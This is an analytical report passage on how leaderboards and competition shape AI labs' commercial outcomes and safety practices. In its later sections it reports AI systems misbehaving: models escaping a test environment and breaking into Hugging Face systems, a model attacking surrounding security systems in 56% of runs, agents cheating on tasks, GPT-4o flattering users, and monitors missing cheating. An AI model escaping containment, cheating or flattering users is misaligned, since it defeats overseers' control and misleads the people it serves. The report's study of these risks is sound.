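Shares in two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell sharply in July 2026 when their competitor Moonshot released Kimi K3. Until then, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weights model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 came third among all models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the Kimi K3 launch with DeepSeek's in January 2025.

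| Change in price | Around DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Around Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |

Zhipu's fall would be expected if investors had been paying for first place among open-weights models, but a strong new competitor would have hurt Zhipu even without a published leaderboard. Alibaba and Tencent also publish good open-weights models, and their shares barely moved. Taboga attributes this to their other businesses, which can earn money from a model, while Zhipu and MiniMax depend much more on the model itself.

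Over the same few days, companies reported earnings, chip shares fell more widely and fighting resumed between the US and Iran. Taboga didn't adjust for any of this, so the price changes in the table don't measure the effect of rank.

A better test would use a ranking that changed while the models stayed the same. One example is Artificial Analysis' October 2026 redesign, which widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model. If the share prices of open-weights labs fell when the new scores came out, investors were probably reacting to the scores, although they also learn something new about the models from harder tests.

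The DeepSeek launch is weaker evidence than it seems that investors reward rank. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) attributes Nvidia's $589 billion loss in market value on 27 January 2025 to DeepSeek's benchmark claims, but it also mentions the low training cost that DeepSeek reported. One of those claims was a score of 79.8% on a 30-problem mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, a difference of less than a fifth of one problem.

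Taboga thinks investors were reacting to how cheaply DeepSeek had trained its model, which fits the share prices better than a reaction to its benchmark scores. If labs can train leading models cheaply, they may need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Meta competes with DeepSeek much more directly than Nvidia does, but its shares rose. DeepSeek had also published its scores on 20 January, several days before most of the fall in Nvidia's shares.

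Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied many more launches, 29 by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and 36 by other developers. They estimated how closely each company's share price follows growth in AI use. Over the five trading days after a launch by one of the five big developers, shares in the companies most exposed to AI use returned 1.7 percentage points more than shares in the least exposed. After adjusting for company size and other common influences, the difference was 0.9 points and only weakly significant. Launches by other developers had a smaller effect.

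This effect has been measured, but it is the effect of model launches on the wider stock market. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps. A model that entered the leaderboards in fifth place also counted the same as one in first.

Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) looks at rank using 392 new benchmark records, but it isn't reliable. It has no named author, and its headline claim that markets "don't care" conflicts with its own table, which lists statistically significant price moves for all four companies shown. Google's shares did 2.4% better than expected around its records, while Microsoft's, the stand-in for OpenAI, did 1.3% worse around OpenAI's records. The test statistic for Microsoft's own four records is infinite, which can happen only if all four had exactly the same return, probably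 because the analysis counted a single launch four times.

### What customers pay for

Customers reward better models, at least on OpenRouter, where a software developer can switch models by changing one line of text. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked each model's weekly revenue there from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Rivals' newer models took roughly four fifths of the lost share. But the typical leading model still on sale a year later earned about as many dollars as before, because the market had grown about twelvefold.

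Zhang and colleagues estimate from these data that a model one standard deviation more capable than another will have about 15 times its market share, other things being equal. By the same formula, a model with a tenth of that advantage would have about 30% more sales. They measured capability from benchmark scores, so their estimate is the best available evidence that higher-scoring models also tend to earn more.

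The formula assumes that sales rise smoothly with capability, so it can't detect a bonus for coming first. Whether such a bonus exists matters for Chen and colleagues' theory, in which labs train for the test if moving up one place brings a large enough gain. If sales do rise smoothly, a lab earns more by building a better model, and an inflated score helps only as long as customers believe it.

The effect of a single rival launch is also hard to detect. A model's share of revenue fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model, and by about 21% in the few four-week periods without such a launch. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on which models gained the lost share rather than on the timing of launches.

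How quickly customers leave a model depends on what they use it for. In programming, a leading model's share of use halved in nine weeks. In role-play, halving took seven months, and in translation the share didn't decline at all. A translation company apparently gains little from switching each time a new model takes the lead.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to switch, and Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably move more slowly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found customers using older and newer versions of open-weights models side by side. Companies may keep an older version because switching would mean repeating their tests and adjusting their software again. The data come from a single period, so they can't show how long customers wait to upgrade.

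Price and reliability matter too. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, found that businesses will pay high prices for important work, while hobbyists prefer cheaper models. A low price alone did not attract customers to unreliable models. Taboga adds that banks, hospitals and public bodies need guarantees about how a supplier handles their data, and someone to hold liable if it fails. In one anecdote from the same paper, the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

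Together, these choices have moved a lot of use away from the labs that usually lead the rankings. According to Taboga, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026, though their token volume grew about 39-fold. Many of the tokens that went to other models were low-priced, so the four labs' share of revenue may have fallen much less.

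Moonshot's experience suggests that a lab can do well without ranking first, perhaps just by staying close to the leaders. Within days of Kimi K3's release, demand exceeded the company's capacity and it paused new subscriptions. It was reportedly seeking to go public at a valuation of about $30 billion, on annual recurring revenue of $300 million. If investors will fund any lab that stays close to the leaders, contest theory predicts that labs will be more cautious and imitate each other more than if investors fund only the winner.

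### Press coverage

It's much less clear whether journalists reward rank. After Llama 4, some criticised companies for caring too much about it. In June 2025, The Information accused developers of "cheating on LMArena" (now Arena) in a headline that began *Zuckerberg Fills Out His AI Dream Team*. In a Bloomberg column, *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, Olson (2025) mocked Meta for trying to catch up with its rivals by copying ChatGPT. Two articles about one company in trouble are weak evidence of how the press covers launches in general.

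Near-ties on Arena would allow a proper test of whether rank itself brings press coverage. When the gap between two models is smaller than the margin of error, luck may decide which ranks first. Researchers could collect many such pairs and count the articles about each model in the following week. If the first-place models consistently got more coverage than the runners-up, rank would almost certainly be the cause, since the models are about equally good. The same comparison would work for sales and share prices.

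### Leaderboards with something to sell

Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, that gives labs and other businesses detailed results based on its visitors' votes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Arena's annualised revenue had passed $30 million. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put annualised revenue at $100 million in June. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January and $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

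Arena's pricing makes the conflict of interest worse. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says the price depends on how many comparisons, votes and prompts a customer uses. If labs pay this way to test models before a launch, Arena earns more when they test more versions, and a lab that tests many versions can get a higher published score by luck. The limit on private versions that Singh and colleagues asked for could therefore reduce Arena's sales. Customers also receive samples of the feedback so they can check their results, and a lab could study those samples to learn what voters like.

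Arena responds that the public does the ranking and that Arena stays neutral. When it announced new funding in 2025, LMArena promised that it would always be "a neutral, open, community-driven space". In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos thanks voters for helping to sustain a "free and independent platform". In October the company argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and it added a ranking of models' alignment.

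Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, which makes it hard for a lab to buy a better rank. But Arena still decides how often each model appears, how many versions a lab may test and when a score becomes public. It also has a strong commercial reason to be fair, because a ranking that nobody trusted would be worth little to its customers. The payments are documented, but favouritism towards paying labs is only suspected. Arena could make this easier to check by publishing how much each lab pays and how many versions it tests.

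Scale AI has a similar conflict of interest. It supplies labs with training data, and in June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in it. That September, Scale launched a leaderboard based on votes from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries (Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025)). It was then offering to rank both Meta, which partly owned it, and Meta's competitors.

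### xAI's contractors

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors were working to raise the position of xAI's Grok on WebDev Arena, Arena's leaderboard for building websites. According to a summary of the report by AI CERTs, which sells AI training certificates, the contractors worked through Outlier, a platform Scale owns, on prompts that resembled the leaderboard's own tasks. Angelopoulos told Business Insider that collecting data this way is a normal part of training a model. Sara Hooker, one of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion*, said that labs have an incentive to game any leaderboard the whole industry relies on.

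This documented practice is better evidence of motive than the audits, because the project's stated aim was a higher rank. It still doesn't settle whether xAI was score-chasing, because the practice may have made Grok better at building websites in general. The report also doesn't show what the project cost or what xAI would otherwise have done with the money, so it isn't evidence that the project took money from safety work.

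The case looks more like competition for a prize than fear of dismissal. A company that only wanted to avoid embarrassment could have settled for a respectable rank, although the people running the project may themselves have worried about what would happen if Grok stayed behind.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's AI team changed after Llama 4's disappointing launch and misleading leaderboard entry. By June 2025, according to The Information, Mark Zuckerberg was personally recruiting a new AI team. Meta invested in Scale largely to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became the boss of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. In November, Smith (2025) wrote in Fortune that LeCun was planning to leave and start a company.

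LeCun later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that Zuckerberg then "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. He added that many people had left and more would follow. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, gives the same account of the sidelining.

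Both articles rely on a single person's interview, so this is an anecdote. LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He had also fallen out with the company over strategy and was starting a business based on a different kind of AI. The Information's report from June 2025 supports the outline, since it also links the new team to Llama 4's poor reception, but it doesn't confirm what Zuckerberg thought of the people involved.

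The episode resembles the career risk that Chevalier and Ellison found among fund managers, but the Llama team had both built a weak model and published misleading scores. Other teams have more reason to chase scores if Zuckerberg was punishing the weak model, and less if he was punishing the misleading scores. LeCun's account suggests that the misleading scores mattered a lot, but one case can't separate the two motives. The penalty fell on the staff, so a founder whose control of the company keeps his own job secure can still create a great deal of career risk for his employees.

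Another of LeCun's complaints is closer to benchmark hugging in the financial sense. He said that Meta's researchers had produced promising new ideas before Llama 4, but the product teams chose what was "essentially safe and proven", and that companies fall behind when they do this. Managers would behave this way if they feared being wrong alone, but also if they sincerely thought the usual methods were better. LeCun considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, so he is unlikely to favor the more charitable explanation.

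Meta, though, offered the most sought-after researchers up to $100 million to leave rival labs. A researcher who can expect offers like that has little to fear from one failed project, and should be more willing to try something unusual than a young fund manager whose next job may be at a smaller fund. Less famous engineers have weaker protection and more reason to stick to familiar methods. To find out whether they do, a study would need to follow several hundred careers and check whether people whose unusual projects failed did worse afterwards than people whose conventional projects failed.

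## What labs' public record shows about safety under competition

Customers switch quickly to better models, so a lab has a reason to release each one as soon as it can, and one way to do that is to shorten testing. Most evidence that labs skimp on safety comes from leaks and journalists, while most evidence of restraint comes from the labs themselves, which want to look careful.

### Less time for testing

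In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI was devoting fewer resources to reducing risks.

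Four days later OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which suggests a partial explanation. OpenAI wrote that it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up, though experts would still do slower "deep dives". A computer can run many tests in a day, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less checking. But automation doesn't explain why OpenAI would put fewer resources into reducing risks. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework.

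A lab can easily miss first place by testing a model for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 led Arena's text table for only four days in autumn 2026. If Anthropic had released it two weeks later, it would probably never have led.

The loss in sales would be smaller. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that a typical leading model loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter within about 12 weeks. If the share falls by the same percentage each week, and falls just as fast while a model awaits release, a two-week delay for testing loses about 11% of that share. A lab that cares mainly about being first therefore has more reason to skip the testing than one that cares mainly about revenue.

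Labs also sometimes publish safety results after releasing a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). A late report prevents outsiders from finding mistakes before the launch, even if the lab finished its testing on time.

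Changes to safety teams are harder to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the team was disbanded, that wouldn't show that OpenAI was doing less of this work, because other teams might have taken it over.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

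The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all take account of what other labs do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

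Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows Google to consider other public models when it decides whether a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks is safe enough to release. If similar models have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own model would probably add little risk. Google can also accept its protection against theft as adequate if it matches that of similar models, even if it falls short of the level the framework recommends.

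Judging security by what similar labs do is the closest equivalent in these policies to a fund manager hugging the index. If every lab did this, they could all be equally easy to steal from and still consider themselves secure.

Google's argument about added risk makes sense for one lab but can leave the whole industry with weak safeguards when every lab uses it. Suppose three labs each block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and one drops to 90%. Attackers will go to that lab, so the other two add little danger by dropping to 91%. But once all three are near 90%, a lab that returns to 99% does little good by itself, because attackers can use the other two.

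The argument doesn't work for accidents, since they don't depend on an attacker choosing the weakest model. If three labs each have an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and one lets its chance rise to 4%, the chance of at least one accident rises from 5.9% to 7.8%. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the framework doesn't list rivals' safeguards among the considerations for release, although Google can still judge its security against theirs.

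Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

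Anthropic says openly that competition changed its safety policy, which is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess about its motives. But the change was to a promise about the future. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, says that earlier versions had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, so the old pledge was weaker than many people thought.

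Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two commitments in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
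| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and some have weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

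Anthropic has promised to wait when it has a comfortable lead or when its rivals are careful too, but not when it is in a close race against careless rivals, where a delay would hurt it the most.

To apply these commitments, Anthropic would need strong evidence about other labs' safeguards, and antitrust law may make that evidence harder to get. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that labs may avoid working together on safety because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A joint pause, for instance, might look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead proposes new legislation and clearer guidance from regulators. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

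Labs also give reasons unrelated to rivals for narrowing their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped covering persuasion in its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through its other policies (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A month later Anthropic decided that its security standard at the time need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from users who got around its safeguards. Either lab might have made the same change without competition.

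### Models that labs delayed, restricted or weakened

OpenAI accepted delays in the summer of 2026. In July, some of its models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in another model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development because the framework required it.

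OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the time and computing power that safety measures took. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run of this kind for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also expanded automatic monitoring of its models, which used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work needed. With a fixed supply of computing power, that leaves about 17% less for the monitored work.

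In September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one test the model refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, so the pause doesn't account for all of it.

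The model, released as GPT-6 Astra, reached the top of the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard despite the delay. It might have led other rankings for longer if it had come out earlier, but nobody can observe that.

The case shows that a fixed threshold can slow a lab even when its rivals keep going. Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The two labs thus made different choices under similar commercial pressure, although their models and safeguards also differed.

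OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Competition for staff, which favors labs with highly ranked models, may therefore also hurt labs that neglect safety. Freedman added that how long such efforts last would depend partly on "market pressures".

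Four months earlier, Anthropic had restricted a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Those organisations used it to secure their software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales.

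The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A lab with a seven-month lead can wait two months without much danger of losing it. The restriction is therefore good evidence that a leader will sometimes hold back, but only weak evidence of how labs behave in a close race. It is unclear whether the restriction lowered Anthropic's rank at the time, but another of its models led the Intelligence Index in November.

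Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot permanently gave up some of the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept more than four fifths of the improvement.

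Moonshot kept its position among open-weights labs despite the lower score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weights models on an Artificial Analysis index in early December. Removing the material is a sensible precaution for a model that anyone can download, because users can strip out a filter. But users can also train the model on the missing material, and its 81% score suggests that the model is still very capable of hacking.

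### Harms that customers notice

Customers can switch to another lab if their AI agent deletes files or ignores instructions, so competition should reduce such faults, and some safety work will pay for itself. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues more broadly that pressure to release new models has given labs strong incentives to build better tools for making models behave as intended.

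Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour in a model. A second model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave researchers "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score they could steadily improve. Misaligned behaviour in Petri's tests fell substantially during 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

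Rinehart shows that models improved while labs were competing, but not that competition caused the improvement. xAI faced the same rivals and, by Rinehart's account, was "a different story altogether". Labs might also have built such tools because their researchers worried about misalignment, or because a failed test embarrassed them. Rinehart also doesn't show that customers bought more from the labs whose scores improved. Labs can optimize for a safety score as they would for any other benchmark. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

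OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that pleasing customers can also create a problem. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily (sycophancy). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

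Users soon complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It had overridden its testers' doubts to please users. The episode concerned users' approval rather than leaderboard rank, so it is not evidence that pursuing rank harmed safety. But a lab that trained a model to win Arena's votes could make the same mistake.

Customers are much worse at noticing rare harms than common failures. If a business gives a model 1,000 tasks a month and the model fails at 1% of them, the business sees about ten failures a month and may look for another supplier. If the model does something catastrophic in one task out of 10 million, the same business would expect to see one catastrophe in about 830 years, so it could not tell from experience that a rival's model was ten times safer. A million such businesses would together see about 100 catastrophes a month.

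Some harms also fall on people who aren't customers. Someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers may be satisfied with the model. A lab that blocks the attack loses a sale, and the hospital it protects pays the lab nothing.

Safeguards against such harms can drive customers away. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers notice each interruption but not the attacks the monitoring prevents, so a rival's product could seem better because its safeguards are looser. However, customers benefit directly when a model stays within the limits they set, so competition should encourage labs to improve that.

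### Why these cases cannot isolate rank

Labs would have reasons to hurry even if every public leaderboard closed. OpenAI and Anthropic would still want fast-growing revenue to show investors, and governments that want their own country to lead in AI would still encourage their labs to move quickly. Anthropic would still believe that careful labs need to stay among the leaders to do useful safety research. Antitrust law could also discourage labs from agreeing to slow down.

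The reasons for caution don't depend on leaderboards either. OpenAI had to respond to a break-in, and both companies had to deal with the US government's voluntary review of new models. A lab that expects a regulator or an angry customer to punish an accident may delay a launch whether it ranks first or tenth. None of these cases shows that a change in rank alone led a lab to change its safety work.

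Counting changes to labs' safety policies doesn't show whether the policies have become stricter overall, because a new version can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind issued four between May 2024 and April 2026. Google DeepMind's latest version recommends stronger security against misuse and adds earlier warning levels, but a GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that outsiders still have little means of holding the company to it. In October 2024 Anthropic apparently loosened its framework by doubling the maximum time between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, but it said frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

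A more useful record would list, for every launch, how many days testers had, when the safety report came out, and whether a rival had just taken the lead. Researchers could then check whether a lab tests for less time after it loses first place. Labs don't routinely publish testing times, however, and the change at OpenAI became public only because people talked to a newspaper.

Researchers would need many launches to detect a small effect. Suppose testing lasts two weeks on average, with a standard deviation of one week, and losing the lead shortens it by three days. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, they would need about 85 launches after a lab had lost the lead and another 85 for comparison. Borri and colleagues' study of share prices covered only 65 launches in total. If losing the lead shortened testing by a week, about 16 launches in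 each group would be enough.

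## Safety rankings, fixed limits and other ways to judge labs

If careful testing lowers a lab's place on the leaderboards, ranking labs on safety too could let customers and journalists reward caution. But a safety ranking only shows how labs compare with each other. Better methods, such as tune-before-test or having labs rank their own models, can make a ranking more accurate, but they don't define what is good enough. A fixed standard does, provided that somebody chooses a sensible one and checks that labs meet it.

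### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026. It tests AI agents in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which each agent cheats on its task. These are the cheating rates for five of the models.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
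| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Astra cheated least of all the models, but whether it is safe enough depends on what it is used for. Given 1,000 tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's, it would cheat on about eight. That might be acceptable in an agent that drafts marketing emails and far too many in one that runs a hospital's computers. The total amount of cheating also depends on how many tasks a model is given. If people gave Astra ten times as many of these tasks as Fable 5.2, Astra would cheat about twice as many times.

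The table is also a poor guide to labs. Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so Google's position depends on which model is counted. There are only 25 scenarios, and a lab that learned what they were could train a model to behave well in them and still sell it if it cheats elsewhere.

Cheating is difficult to count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search other models' reasoning and actions during its tests for steps that the rules prohibited. AISI checked this monitor against examples that people had found, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* still treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. AISI also warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheated no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

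Arena added an Alignment ranking to its tables for agents in October 2026. Another of those tables, the *Coding Index* (2026), draws on more than a million user sessions, so the company can observe a much wider range of work than 25 scenarios cover. But a user who doesn't notice that an agent cheated may well mark the task as a success, so a safety ranking will miss the best-hidden misbehaviour to the extent that it relies on users' reactions.

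### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability and compared it with the same models' results on safety tests. More capable models scored higher on many of the safety tests. A lab could therefore announce progress on safety just by training a more capable model, and a ranking built from such tests would largely repeat the capability leaderboards.

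Gray Swan's rates don't seem to follow capability so closely. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index but cheated about five times as often. One pair of models is very weak evidence, though. Repeating Ren and colleagues' calculation with every model in the tracker would be a better test, and worth doing each time the scenarios change.

### The AI Safety Index

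The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and organised them into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded nine companies in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

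The experts grade against absolute standards, so the companies' scores, unlike Arena's ratings, can all fall at once. A comparison with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) shows that this nearly happened in 2026.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, 2.67 | 1st, 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd, 2.08 | 3rd, 2.01 |
| Meta | 6th, 1.10 | 4th, 1.32 |
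| Z.ai | 5th, 1.12 | 5th, 0.88 |
| Alibaba | 8th, 0.98 | 6th, 0.87 |
| xAI | 4th, 1.17 | 7th, 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 7th, 1.02 | 8th, 0.47 |

OpenAI came second both times, but its grade fell from C+ to C. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved. Alibaba rose two places even though its score fell, because xAI and DeepSeek fell further. The index also added two indicators on current harms, which may explain some of these changes, so a difference of a few hundredths of a point means little.

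The highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking was again a C+. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping very powerful AI under control.

### Did the index change what labs do?

Meta is the most plausible example of a lab that responded to the index. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C− and its grade for sharing information rose from D− to D+, while its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−. The two grades that rose depend heavily on what a company publishes. Meta may have wanted a better rank, but legal deadlines seem at least as likely an explanation. The institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the US and Europe approached.

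By contrast, the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, a retreat reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). (Lower-ranked companies had fewer pledges to weaken.) Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, between the two editions, but its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The institute urged the company to reverse the change, so the experts apparently thought that other improvements outweighed it. The ranking gives a lab little reason to keep a major commitment if the lab expects to stay in first place without it.

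The institute also advises each company on how to raise its next score "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice would change who makes decisions, such as the recommendation that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. A company could follow other advice, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, largely by writing a document.

Researchers could use this advice to run a fairly good test of the index's influence. They could check whether companies adopt the changes the institute recommended to them more often than similar changes it recommended only to their rivals. If so, the index probably has some effect, since new laws would usually push companies toward both sets of changes.

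### Judging one lab on its own

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct, and its answer didn't depend on whether other labs were better or worse. But METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

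A safety verdict that comes with a reason is more useful than a rank, because readers can tell from the reason when the verdict will stop being true. If Anthropic's models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough damage, Anthropic will need a new argument for a more capable model, even if it still ranks first in the AI Safety Index.

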